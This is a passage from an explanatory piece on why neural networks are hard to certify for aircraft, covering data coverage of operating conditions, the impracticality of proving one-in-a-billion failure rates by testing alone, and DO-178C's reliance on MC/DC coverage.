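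Still, checking which operating conditions the data covers is useful even if it doesn't predict failures. A company that finds it has no pictures of fog at night can collect some or tell pilots not to use the system in those conditions, but it can't do either for an uncovered neuron.

Statistical performance tests need less separate validation because they measure errors directly, but the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. For large passenger aircraft, regulators usually expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Manufacturers of ordinary software can't do this either, which is why DO-178C relies on requirements, reviews and coverage instead of a measured failure rate. A manufacturer can limit the harm a network does by having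 ordinary software check its output. But until there is a substitute for the evidence that MC/DC provides, it makes sense to keep neural networks out of functions where a single undetected error could cause a crash.
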